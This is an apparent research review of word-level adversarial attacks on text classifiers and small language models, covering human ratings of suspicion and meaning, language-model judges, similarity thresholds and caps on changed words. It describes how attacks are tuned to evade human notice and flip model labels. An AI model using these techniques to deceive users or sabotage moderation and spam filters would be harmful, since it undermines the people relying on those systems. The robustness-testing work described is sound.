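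### How suspicious a text looks

Since suspicion comes in degrees, Tonni and colleagues used a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk rated about 3,000 sentences from film reviews, including originals and versions altered by four attacks: TextFooler, BAE, a synonym attack called Alzantot and a misspelling attack called Pruthi.

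The average suspicion rating was 2.05 for unaltered sentences, 2.23 for Alzantot's, 2.24 for TextFooler's, 2.55 for Pruthi's and 2.68 for BAE's. The differences between the unaltered sentences and those from Alzantot and TextFooler fell just short of statistical significance. BAE's sentences looked the most suspicious here but less suspicious than TextFooler's in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, and Tonni and colleagues do not know why.

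The share of texts counted as suspicious depends heavily on the cut-off. Readers suspected 27% of the altered sentences if only ratings of 4 and 5 count, and 71% if any rating above 1 counts. Tonni and colleagues note that the looser cut-off brings their result closer to the 60.3% in the earlier survey. But it also makes 61% of the *unaltered* sentences suspicious, compared with 21.4% in that survey. With either cut-off, readers suspected altered sentences only about 10 percentage points more often than unaltered ones, compared with 39 points in the earlier survey. A suspicion rate therefore means little without the rate for unaltered texts, measured with the same question.

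Readers also disagreed with one another. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same rating to only 43. On average, a rating was 0.61 away from the middle of the three, where 0 would mean full agreement and 1.33 is the maximum.

None of the standard similarity scores can replace these ratings, because their correlation with suspicion was close to zero. BLEURT, a learned measure, had the strongest correlation at −0.14, while BERTScore's was −0.09. These scores compare a text with its original, which the reader of a phishing email doesn't see.

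Tonni and colleagues then trained models to predict the ratings. The best one averaged the predictions of a version of BERT that read the sentence and a model that used 322 numerical features. These features included the share of words changed, the output of grammar checkers and programs that detect adversarial text, and a suspicion score from GPT-4. The averaged predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.515, so they account for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. BERT alone reached a correlation of 0.396.

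A weak predictor of suspicion can still improve an attack. When TextFooler had to keep the predicted suspicion below 2.5, readers thought the new version looked more human than the ordinary one in 18 of 23 pairs. This result is statistically significant, but the sample was small and included only texts for which TextFooler's usual version scored badly and the predictor could improve it. An evaluator can use a predictor with a correlation of 0.515 to discard the worst candidates before people read the rest, but the correlation is too low to judge a single text.

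### Language models as judges

A large language model can answer the same questions as a human reader at a small fraction of the cost. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) is an early comparison in which ChatGPT and three English teachers rated the fluency and meaning of news headlines altered by three attacks. According to Tonni and colleagues' summary, ChatGPT preferred the human-written headlines to the altered ones. This shows that the model can tell the two groups apart on average, which is easier than deciding whether a particular text is still valid.

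Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) tested that harder task in *SPARTA*. Their attack rephrases requests to models that outline an object in a picture, such as "the sauce". They labelled 310 pairs of original and altered requests by hand and compared their labels with those of two language models. With a simple prompt, Qwen3-32B accepted 96% of the valid paraphrases, but only 48% of everything it accepted was valid. Relying on its labels would have about doubled the count of valid examples.

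Some of the accepted requests were hard to understand. One replaced "the sauce" with a 22-word description of something "neither the main ingredient nor the garnish". Zinkovich and colleagues improved the check with detailed instructions, ten worked examples, a filter for changed capital letters and final punctuation, and a minimum cosine similarity of 0.825. With these changes, 67% of the paraphrases that passed were valid, and the check found 85% of all the valid ones. It still overcounted valid paraphrases by about a quarter, partly because their strict definition makes a paraphrase invalid if a capital letter changes, which few people testing a spam filter would care about.

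The cosine filter helped, even though cosine scores can't distinguish "good" from "bad", because the filter and the language model make different mistakes. Comparing embeddings can detect when a text differs greatly from the original, which the language model failed to detect in the riddles.

Prompts that work well on one collection of texts may not work well on another. In *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a benchmark with sentence pairs from ten domains, the simplest prompt gave the best results, with an average error of 20.9%. No model or prompt did well on every part of the benchmark. In some cases, changing a verb from active to passive was enough to make the model err under every prompt.

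Current language models seem to judge labels better than they judge paraphrases. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used a language model to decide whether machine-written texts were hateful. Its labels matched people's on 86.4% of 7,838 texts from an existing collection and on 87.6% of 900 new ones. Among the new texts, it labelled 58 hateful that people considered harmless and made the opposite mistake on 19. This bias is a problem for someone testing a moderation system, because a judge that still labels a post hateful after the attack has made it harmless will count the attack as a valid success.

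Those texts were ordinary output that no attack had altered. Adversarial examples could be harder to judge, particularly if the victim is also a language model, because wording that misleads the victim may also mislead a judge with similar training. The evidence is less encouraging for ratings of suspicion. GPT-4's ratings suggested to Tonni and colleagues that the model was better at detecting alterations than at predicting what people would find suspicious. It gave a genuine review a 4 because of the phrase "yawning with admiration".

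*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether a model is good enough to judge a particular task. Several people and the model label the same items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model each match the rest of the group, with a small allowance in the model's favour because it is cheaper. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a paper about the inner workings of language models, used the test with only three annotators and 50 items per task. Its judges won against two of the three people on one task and all three on the other. A pass applies only to the task and kind of text sampled, so a judge that has passed on ordinary reviews needs a new test on adversarial ones.

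### A small human check

Small human checks can produce flattering results. Jin and colleagues had judges rate each altered text as similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (half a point) or dissimilar (0), and TextFooler averaged 0.91 on 100 film reviews. But when Herel and colleagues tested TextFooler on the same kind of film reviews, people accepted fewer than half of its successful attacks. *PromptRobust* (2023), which presents a set of attacks on the instructions people give to language models, reports that five volunteers checked 100 altered prompts and found at least 85% of them acceptable.

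Morris and colleagues object to asking whether two texts are "similar", since people may say yes just because few words differ. They would ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. The question's wording can't explain the whole gap between the two TextFooler results, however, because Herel and colleagues also asked about "similar meaning". Their study used a different victim model and a pass mark instead of partial credit, and either could have lowered its figure.

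The following procedure borrows from these studies and needs about 100 altered texts and at least three readers for each.

1. Draw the altered texts at random from all the attack's successes. Picking good-looking ones by hand defeats the purpose. When comparing several attacks, take the same number from each and match them for the share of words changed, or a cautious attack will look better for that reason alone.

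2. Use the originals of the same texts as controls, in equal numbers. Divide the readers into two groups and the texts into two halves. One group reads the first half altered and the second half unaltered, and the other group does the reverse. Nobody then sees two versions of one text, and every altered text has its own original for comparison. Add a few texts whose meaning has plainly been reversed, to catch readers who are not paying attention, and leave these out of the results.

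3. Ask for the label first, one text at a time, without mentioning that a program may have changed anything. Offer "can't tell" as an answer. If the attacker needs only part of the meaning to survive, ask about that part: "What is this message offering?" or "Does this post insult anyone?"

4. Once the readers have labelled everything, explain that a computer may have altered some of the texts, and show them again one at a time. Ask how clear each text is, then how likely it is that a computer altered it, on the scale from 1 to 5. Dyrmishi and colleagues mentioned alterations at the start and asked about labels and suspicion together, so their participants may have been looking for odd words while they chose a label. Give every reader the same information about how many texts are altered. When Tonni and colleagues told readers that most were, the average rating rose from 2.35 to 2.60, though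 the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

5. Show the altered texts beside their originals only at the end, because a reader who has seen the original can no longer judge the altered version on its own. Ask how far the reader agrees that the changes preserve the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues suggest requiring an average of at least 4. Then ask whether the changes have added any grammatical errors.

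6. Take the majority label for each text, and report the results for altered and unaltered texts side by side, along with how often the readers disagreed.

A sample of 100 altered texts and 100 originals is enough to detect serious damage. If readers give the correct label to 72% of the altered texts and 89% of the originals, the difference is 17 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points (treating the two sets of answers as independent). The sample is too small to rank two attacks whose results differ by five points.

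The controls also affect the valid success rate. Consider an attack that succeeds on 80% of texts. If 28.1% of those successes have disputed labels, the rate in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, removing them all leaves 80% × 71.9% = 57.5%. Removing only the 16.9 points by which disagreement exceeded the rate on unaltered reviews leaves 80% × 83.1% = 66.5%. Reporting both figures shows how much of the correction depends on the quality of the original labels.

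If thousands more texts need grading, a language model can grade them once it has passed the Alternative Annotator Test, with the readers' existing answers as the sample.

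## Set the constraints and see what they cost

A quality measure becomes a constraint when a tester sets a threshold for it and the attack discards every candidate that fails to meet it. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its limits to values that human readers supported, and its success rate on short film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. In *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied the limits and the supply of substitute words separately to see the effect of each. Both teams attacked classifiers built on BERT, and nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on a large language model.

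### Thresholds set by human ratings

Before changing TextFooler, Morris and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that altered texts preserved the original meaning. Ten people rated each of 100 successful examples per dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Alzantot averaged 2.70, both well below the team's minimum of 4 ("agree"). Alzantot uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of altered texts and repeatedly combines and changes the most promising. In one failure, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

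The team then looked for limits that would bring the average up to 4.

- Word similarity: TextFooler accepts a substitute if the cosine similarity between its word vector and the original's is at least 0.5. Workers saw pairs of words and said whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. From the ratings at each level of similarity, the team chose a minimum of 0.9.
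- Sentence similarity: with the word limit at 0.9, they generated examples at minimum similarities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and had people rate 100 from each. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning had survived.
- Grammar: LanguageTool must find no errors that the original did not have.

The resulting attack is called TFAdjusted. The table shows each result for TextFooler, then for TFAdjusted. SNLI and MNLI consist of sentence pairs, and the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other.

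| Dataset | Success rate | Meaning rating (1–5) | Examples with added grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% → 13.9% | 3.41 → 4.06 | 52.8% → 0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% → 5.3% | 3.05 → 3.94 | 61.2% → 0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews (MR) | 86.6% → 10.6% | 3.37 → 4.18 | 28.3% → 0% |
| SNLI | 94.5% → 7.2% | – | 26.7% → 0% |
| MNLI | 95.1% → 14.8% | – | 20.1% → 0% |

The altered texts also became harder to spot. Workers shown a mixture of original and altered MR reviews told them apart with 69.2% accuracy for TextFooler's changes and 58.8% for TFAdjusted's, compared with 50% for guessing.

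Some of the improvement in quality is built into the method. Grammar errors drop to zero because the attack discards every candidate in which LanguageTool finds a new one, so the error count isn't independent evidence of quality. Human readers would probably still find some errors that LanguageTool misses. The meaning ratings are near 4 partly because the team chose the sentence threshold that produced such ratings. The ratings before and after also cover different texts, because TFAdjusted succeeded on only about one in ten of the short reviews, presumably the easiest to attack.

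Raters also disagreed considerably, so an average of 4 doesn't mean that everyone accepts every example. At the chosen sentence threshold, the most popular of the five possible answers received 5.6 of the ten votes on average.

Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts on MR reviews, which show what the limits accept and reject. TextFooler succeeded on nine of the ten and TFAdjusted on one. In that review, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", while TFAdjusted changed it to "some clever traits". The tighter limits also blocked a change from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which reverses the point of the sentence. But they also blocked a change from "passable date film" to "presentable date film", which many readers would probably accept.

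The team concluded from the low success rates that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. That conclusion is too strong if the limits reject many valid changes. After Herel and colleagues' human check, TextFooler's success rate on the same kind of film review was still 41.5%, about four times TFAdjusted's 10.6%. The rates are not directly comparable, because Herel and colleagues used a different victim model and a more lenient pass mark. Still, the 10.6% is better read as the success rate under one strict set of rules than as the share of reviews for which a valid adversarial example exists.

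### What each limit costs

Morris and colleagues removed each limit in turn and reran the attack to find out which one was responsible. The table gives the success rates.

| Limit removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
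| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |

Removing the word limit restores most of the lost success. On IMDB, the attack does slightly better than the original TextFooler (87.1% against 85.0%), even with the sentence limit of 0.98 and the grammar check still in place. On the much shorter MR reviews, it reaches only 52.9%, against 86.6% for TextFooler. Text length is a likely reason, because one changed word moves the score less in a longer text, as with perplexity. A sentence limit is therefore less strict on longer texts, while a word limit applies equally to every swap.

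The grammar check lowers the success rate by only 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points because the other limits are already in place. On its own it could lower the rate much more, since over half of TextFooler's successful attacks on IMDB and Yelp introduced new grammatical errors. Experiments that remove one limit at a time measure how much that limit lowers the rate beyond what the others already do.

A similarity threshold is also only meaningful for the model that computes the score. The 0.98 in TFAdjusted applies to a BERT sentence encoder trained to judge similarity, not to USE, the encoder in TextFooler. With USE, the same threshold could be far too strict or have almost no effect. In the strictest setting that Zhan and colleagues tested on news articles and short reviews, average USE similarity never exceeded 0.921, so a minimum of 0.98 would reject most of those texts. But on long Yelp reviews,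 *PivotAttack* (2026) reports average USE similarities between 0.993 and 0.995 for six attacks. A minimum of 0.98 would hardly affect these attacks, although their grammatical error rates ranged from 0.27 to 0.73.

Published thresholds are easy to misread for another reason. For Alzantot's word limit, Zhan and colleagues list a minimum similarity of 0.5, while Morris and colleagues list 0.75. Both numbers may describe the same rule. For word vectors u and v of length 1,

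‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between them, so a *maximum* squared distance of 0.5 is the same as a *minimum* cosine of 0.75. TextFooler's sentence limit has a similar problem. Zhan and colleagues give it as 0.5, whereas Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, cite the TextFooler paper for a common threshold of 0.84. They measure angular similarity, 1 − θ/π, on which 0.84 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88. A tester who copies a threshold therefore needs the encoder and the scale as well as the number.

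### Better search or looser limits

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had reported for their attack. TextFooler used both a different search method and looser constraints, so it was unclear which accounted for the higher rate. Morris and colleagues separated the two effects by running both search methods under both sets of constraints on 1,000 MR reviews.

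| Constraints | Search method | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's (greedy) | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77.0 |
| TextFooler's | Alzantot's (genetic) | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,225.7 |
| TFAdjusted's | TextFooler's (greedy) | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27.1 |
| TFAdjusted's | Alzantot's (genetic) | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,431.6 |

The genetic search succeeded slightly more often than the greedy search under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's published lead came from its looser constraints. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with less than four for changing the search method. The genetic search needed about 42 times as many queries as the greedy search under TextFooler's constraints and about 164 times as many under TFAdjusted's.

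Small differences in such tables deserve caution. The 91.1% for TextFooler on MR conflicts with the 86.6% in the team's own before-and-after comparison, and that unexplained gap is larger than the one between the search methods.

Later work still changes limits and search methods together. Zhan and colleagues point to Improved-GA, which refined Alzantot's search method but also raised the number of candidates per word from 8 to 50. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) attacked one BERT classifier with two ready-made attacks. TextFooler succeeded on 66.7% of texts and A2T on 25.4%, so the classifier would seem much safer to someone who ran only A2T. Among other differences, A2T requires a word similarity of 0.8 instead of TextFooler's 0.5 and considers 20 candidates instead of 50.

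### Where a constraint makes other things worse

TFAdjusted changed several limits at once, whereas Zhan and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed one part of the search space at a time. They attacked BERT classifiers of film reviews (MR and SST2) and of news articles on four topics (AG News), and averaged each result over two runs of 500 texts.

They first compared sources of substitutes. The hand-compiled dictionaries WordNet and HowNet offer few substitutes per word, so attacks that use them need few queries but succeed less often. Masked language models, which suggest words for a gap in a sentence, and the word vectors used by TextFooler offer more substitutes, and attacks that use them succeed more often but need more queries. Substitutes from WordNet and the word vectors raised perplexity most. A masked model based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, added the fewest grammar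 errors and sometimes left fewer than the original text had.

Allowing more candidates per word improves an attack, but the number of queries grows faster than the number of successes. On AG News, going from 10 to 50 candidates raised queries by 121% and successes by 19%, in relative terms. The share of words changed fell by a relative 15%, because having more candidates makes it easier to find one swap that flips the label. Extra candidates made little difference with WordNet and HowNet, which have few synonyms for each word.

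The constraints had side effects on quality, some of them the opposite of what a tester would expect.

| Constraint | Success | What improves | What can get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum sentence similarity | falls, more with USE than with BERTScore | most quality measures | grammar, in some tests with USE above 0.90 |
| Minimum word similarity | falls | no consistent gain | grammar in every test; with greedy search on film reviews, also perplexity, words changed and sentence similarity |
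| Same part of speech | falls | perplexity | grammar; slightly more words changed and slightly lower similarity |
| No changes to stop words (such as "the" and "when") | generally falls | perplexity, grammar and words changed, in most tests | very little |

One possible reason the part-of-speech rule adds grammar errors is that a word's nearest neighbours in vector space include its other inflected forms. "Films" is very close in meaning to "film", and both are nouns, so the swap passes both the word-similarity limit and the part-of-speech rule but can still produce "a films". The error counts from Morris and colleagues fit this explanation. In 3,115 altered texts, LanguageTool found "a" or "an" before a plural 294 times, compared with 20 in the originals, and the wrong verb form in phrases such as "can't compares" 328 times, compared with 25. Stricter word-similarity limits also leave fewer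 candidates, so the attack may have to change more words before the label flips.

These results support adding a grammar check whenever a word limit is in use, as TFAdjusted does. They also show why a tester who adds a constraint should remeasure every aspect of quality, not only the one the constraint is meant to improve.

### Two standard search spaces

Zhan and colleagues turned their findings into two standard settings so that later studies could compare search methods on equal terms. The Search Space for ImPerceptibility (SSIP) is for attacks that must go unnoticed. The Search Space for EffecTiveness (SSET) is for producing many adversarial examples, for purposes such as testing robustness or adding training data.

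| Setting | SSIP | SSET |
|---|---|---|
| Source of substitutes | HowNet | masked language model (RoBERTa) |
| Candidates per word | 20 | 20 |
| Minimum sentence similarity | 0.95 on BERTScore | none |
| Minimum word similarity | none | none |
| Same part of speech | not required | not required |
| Stop words | protected | open to change |

They then ran eight published attacks in both spaces and with their original settings. The table shows three of them on AG News. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, and Faster-GA is a quicker version of Alzantot's genetic attack.

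| Attack and setting | Success | Queries per success | Rise in perplexity | Added grammar errors | Words changed | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS, SSIP | 20.8% | 1,133 | 46.9% | 0.068 | 5.2% | 0.911 |
| PWWS, original | 46.5% | 835 | 459.7% | 0.797 | 17.8% | 0.846 |
| PWWS, SSET | 82.1% | 612 | 153.8% | −0.022 | 22.8% | 0.821 |
| TextFooler, SSIP | 8.3% | 947 | 51.6% | 0.167 | 6.1% | 0.914 |
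| TextFooler, original | 50.6% | 482 | 444.5% | 1.195 | 23.5% | 0.872 |
| TextFooler, SSET | 85.2% | 314 | 218.8% | −0.043 | 27.8% | 0.809 |
| Faster-GA, SSIP | 20.9% | 25,315 | 53.5% | 0.005 | 7.9% | 0.892 |
| Faster-GA, original | 16.5% | 3,375 | 73.5% | 0.191 | 12.1% | 0.889 |
| Faster-GA, SSET | 41.8% | 2,606 | 47.6% | −0.118 | 12.5% | 0.854 |

The paper describes the words-changed column as a number of words, but the values must be percentages. One entry for MR is 23.16, although MR texts average only 20 words. TextFooler's entry for MR under its original settings is 19.61, close to the 18.9% that Morris and colleagues measured.

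Averaged over all eight attacks and both datasets (AG News and MR), the success rate is 27.6% in SSIP, 52.3% with the original settings and 82.0% in SSET. In SSIP, the attacks change less than half as many words as with their original settings and raise perplexity about a quarter as much. Part of that difference again arises because only successful attacks are scored for quality, so an attack that succeeds on 8% of articles is scored on only those 8%. *LBA* (2026) deals with this by excluding from its quality comparison any attack whose success rate is more than 20% below those of the others.

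The original settings are often a poor compromise. For PWWS on AG News, SSET nearly doubles the success rate and cuts the rise in perplexity by two-thirds, but it changes more words and lowers the similarity score. In all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, SSET produced more successes than the original settings, and in 12 it also produced a smaller rise in perplexity. Even in the strict space, SSIP, Faster-GA succeeds more often than with its original settings on both datasets and scores better on all four quality measures, but it needs more than seven times as many queries per success.

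The PSO attack, which adapts the particle swarm optimisation search method, also gives a fairly clean estimate of how much SSIP's similarity limit lowers success rates. PSO already takes its substitutes from HowNet and protects stop words, but it has no similarity limit. Moving it into SSIP therefore adds only that limit, a minimum BERTScore, and a cap of 20 candidates, which matters little with HowNet. Its success rate fell from 56.8% to 25.6% on AG News and from 90.1% to 47.5% on MR, while the share of words changed fell by roughly half or more.

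Zhan and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the search space matters much more than the search method. On AG News, the success rates of the eight attacks within SSET range from 37.2% for Alzantot to 94.0% for PSO, a spread almost as wide as the gap between PWWS's success rates in SSIP and SSET. Part of that spread is artificial because, to save time, they cut the genetic attacks' pool size from 60 to 10 and the number of rounds from 20 to 10. This probably explains why Alzantot trails TextFooler by 48 points here after slightly beating it in the search comparison on MR reviews. Comparing search methods fairly requires the same query budget as well as the same constraints.

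A more serious problem with SSET is that none of the seven measures in the comparison checks whether the altered text still fits its original label, and no people read the results. SSET has no rule to stop a masked language model from replacing "good" with "bad", a swap that the automatic scores can miss. BAE and CLARE also use masked models, and readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey labelled their output correctly little more often than by guessing. Yet by default those two attacks require minimum similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, a requirement that SSET drops.

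This weakens Zhan and colleagues' case for using SSET to produce training data and test robustness, since both need correct labels. The risk of wrong labels is greatest for film reviews, where one word can reverse the opinion and SSET's success rates range from 75% to almost 100%. Replacing a few words is less likely to turn a sports report into a business report. Until someone checks the labels, SSET's success rates are upper limits on the valid success rate.

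### What carries over to large language models

The closest parallel to TFAdjusted on larger models is the work of Formento and colleagues, who attacked two small, downloadable language models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their attack prompts the model to state its confidence in its answer and keeps a synonym if that confidence drops. It could change at most five words per text and had to keep an angular similarity of at least 0.84 to the original. It succeeded on 19.7% of film-review sentences and 30.7% of AG News texts with Llama, and on 17.9% and 38.3% with Mistral. Allowing more changed words or more synonyms per word raised the success rate, as in the experiments on BERT. They did not vary the similarity limit, so the study doesn't show how a stricter one would affect the success rate.

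The output suggests that 0.84 is loose for these models too. In one success, the attack turned "a refreshingly serious look at young women" into "a blithely serious heed at young women". With Llama as the victim, it raised the average perplexity of the film-review sentences from 69.8 to 111.2.

In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack on BERT and on language models, changing at most 15% of the text. The attack prepares altered texts on other classifiers and then tries them on the victim model.

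| Victim | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.8% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 64.4% |

Under the same limit, attacks succeeded less often against the language models than against BERT, but they still succeeded on about two-thirds of the Yelp reviews. The comparison measures only success rate, so an unknown share of these successes may come from changing the meaning of the text. All three models are also well behind current ones.

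TFAdjusted checks its limits at every step of an attack, whereas Liu and colleagues let the altered text exceed the limit temporarily, then restore original words until it complies. Raising the temporary allowance from 17.5% to 20% increased success against BERT on AG News from 50.2% to 58.8%, although the final texts had to meet the same 15% limit. A tester should therefore report whether a limit applies throughout the search or only to the final text.

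Stricter similarity limits may not reduce the success of attacks written by language models. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) used GPT-4o to write altered texts and found a slightly higher success rate on spam messages and hate speech when the minimum similarity was 7 than when it was 5, on the paper's own scale. Filtering a fixed set of texts more strictly can only remove successes, so the increase must come from chance or from differences in what the model wrote. For synonym attacks, tighter limits should reduce success on any victim, but we don't know by how much on current language models.

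### In what order to set them

TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends basing thresholds on human evaluation. The steps below are ordered, based on the findings above, to limit how much human rating is needed.

1. Choose the source of substitutes, because it determines which errors to expect. Word vectors tend to produce awkward phrases and wrong inflections, while masked language models produce fluent text that may have changed its meaning. Add any condition that comes from the attacker's aim and not from text quality. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025), for example, uses a constraint that aims each alteration at one chosen model.

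2. Set the word limit. People can rate pairs of words before anyone has run an attack, and in TFAdjusted this limit had the largest effect. The ratings ignore context, so a pair that people accept in general can still go wrong in a particular sentence.

3. Protect stop words and add a grammar check. Doing this before setting the sentence limit means that people rate the kind of text the finished attack will produce.

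4. Set the sentence limit with the other rules in place. Generate examples at several thresholds, from texts as long as those in the real test, and have people rate about 100 from each. Choose the loosest threshold at which they agree that the meaning survives and still give the correct label.

5. Choose the number of candidates last. Increase it until the success rate levels off or the attack reaches the query budget.

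6. Keep all these settings fixed when comparing attacks or victim models, and report the success rate under a looser and a stricter setting as well. A model that looks safe only under the strictest rules has not shown much.

The clearest sign that a constraint is too loose is when the victim model is right to change its answer. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes an attack on a text-to-image model where the only limit was an edit distance of 2. The attack changed "bear" to "beer" and "bananas" to "bandanas", and the model correctly drew what the new text described. A rule against turning one English word into another prevents this.

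A limit is also too loose if it rejects almost nothing. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of language models that review scientific papers, TextFooler's altered papers averaged 0.99 on BERTScore. SSIP's minimum of 0.95 would probably let nearly all of them through, although the same minimum halved PSO's success on short texts. Counting how many candidates each limit rejects is a quick way to find limits that are too loose.

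Limits that are too tight are harder to notice because the surviving examples look good. One sign is that the attack stops early, as when TFAdjusted's average fell to 27 queries per review because so few substitutes were left. Another is that nearly all the successes make the same kind of change, such as turning a singular noun into a plural. To check directly, the tester can switch the limit off, collect the successes it would have blocked, and have people rate a sample. If the raters accept most of these examples, the limit should be loosened.

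Tight limits also increase the work needed for the human check. Producing 100 altered texts for people to read takes attacks on about 115 MR reviews at TextFooler's success rate, and about 940 at TFAdjusted's.

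## Limit how much of each document is changed

An attack can limit the share of words it changes, called the perturbation rate, by setting a fixed cap, penalizing changes during the search, or undoing changes that prove unnecessary. The limits in the previous section do not restrict this rate directly, because they apply to single substitutions or to a score for the whole text. The rate depends heavily on document length and is a weaker guide to text quality than many researchers assume.

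### Caps, penalties and pruning

Alzantot's genetic attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) could change at most 20% of the words in a film review and 25% of the words in the sentences it altered for SNLI. Later attacks use similar limits but apply them at different points. Li and colleagues stop the search and record a failure once it has tried to change 30% of a text's tokens (words or parts of words). In *TextHacker* (2022), Yu, Wang and colleagues let their attack change any number of words at first, but count a success only if the final text differs from the original in less than 25% of its words.

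A cap sets a maximum but does nothing to bring the rate below it. *Text Hoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) adds a penalty for changes to the quantity that its attack, TextHoaxer, minimises. The attack sees only the victim's predicted label. It starts by replacing words at random until the victim makes a mistake, then tries to bring the text back towards the original without losing the mistake. Each word is a vector, and pᵢ is the shift from the original word at position i to its substitute. The attack minimises

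−λ₁ × sim(x, x′) + λ₂ × Σ ‖pᵢ‖² + λ₃ × Σ |γᵢ|

where x is the original text, x′ is the altered one, sim is their similarity according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, and γᵢ is the size of the shift at position i. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are 1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first term rewards similarity between the whole texts, and the second discourages substitutes far from the original word. The third is the sparsity term, which pushes the size of each shift towards zero.

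After every update, the attack chooses the synonym closest to the shifted vector at each position. The list of synonyms includes the original word, so a small enough shift restores it. In the published update rule, the sparsity term stops reducing a shift once it is 0.1 or smaller, when the original word should usually be the closest. Ye and colleagues do not report a run without the sparsity term, so how much it contributes to the attack's results is unknown.

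Pruning, or undoing unnecessary changes, is simpler, and a tester can add it to almost any attack. In Li and colleagues' attack, it cut the average share of text changed from 11.28% to 7.26%. The success rate stayed at 96.58%. Pruning can't lower it, because the attack reverses any restoration that would make it fail. Perplexity rose by 35.2 instead of 85.2. Queries roughly doubled, from 31 to 63 per text, because pruning tests every changed token once.

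Pruning adds relatively few queries to attacks that already use many. TextFooler needed 1,134 queries to change about 13 words in a long film review, so pruning would add roughly 1%. The tester should check the constraints again after each restoration, though. If an attack has changed "a film" to "some films", restoring only the first word produces "a films". A single pass may also miss the smallest set of changes, since the result depends on the order in which the attack restores the words.

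TextHacker combines pruning with further substitution. Like TextHoaxer, it uses only the victim model's predicted labels and starts from a text with many random substitutions. It then picks a few changed words, restores some, swaps others for different synonyms, and checks the label. If the label is still wrong, those positions probably matter little, so the attack lowers their weights. If the correct label returns, the attack raises their weights and rejects the new version. In the next round, it is most likely to pick words with low weights. On IMDB film reviews, the full attack changed 3.4% of the words, compared with 6.2% without the weights.

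### The same cap at different lengths

A 20% cap allows two changed words in a 10-word sentence and 40 in a 200-word review. If each word has 50 possible substitutes, the attack can choose from 113,000 altered versions of the sentence (10 × 50 with one change plus 45 × 50² with two) and about 10^110 of the review. The cap could therefore block most attacks on the sentence while hardly restricting attacks on the review.

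Alzantot's results fit this pattern. The SNLI sentences altered by the attack averaged nine words, so the 25% cap allowed two changes. The attack succeeded on 70% of them, compared with 97% of film reviews. According to Jin and colleagues' comparison, it changed an average of 23% of the words in SNLI, close to the limit, and 14.7% in the reviews, well below the limit for reviews. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* attributes the lower success rate to sentence length, although the two tasks also differ in other ways. However, length had little effect on the success rate in *TextBugger* (2018), which attacked commercial sentiment services with documents of up to 200 words.

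Yu and colleagues require that less than 25% of the words be changed, a limit that can be stricter in practice for short texts because changed words are counted whole. An attack may change only one word in an eight-word text, since two would be exactly 25%. No successful attack on a four-word text can qualify, since changing one word already reaches 25%.

The lowest possible rate also depends on document length, since an attack has to change at least one word. That is 10% of a 10-word sentence but 0.5% of a 200-word review. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (2022) presents TAMPERS, an attack designed to change as little as possible. TAMPERS reduced the rate substantially on long reviews but much less on short ones, where it still had to change around two words. TextHacker changed 3.4% of the words in IMDB reviews, which average about 215 words, and 11.4% in MR reviews,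 which average about 20. That is roughly seven words per IMDB review and two per MR review, so the longer reviews had the lower rate even though TextHacker changed more words in them.

Replacing the percentage with a fixed number of words creates the opposite problem, because a cap of five words allows an attack to change half of a 10-word sentence but only 2.5% of a 200-word review. A test with documents of very different lengths needs a separate cap for each range of lengths, or a percentage combined with a maximum number of words. A limit of "20%, but never more than ten words" would allow two changed words in the sentence and ten in the review.

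### The expected rate under a cap

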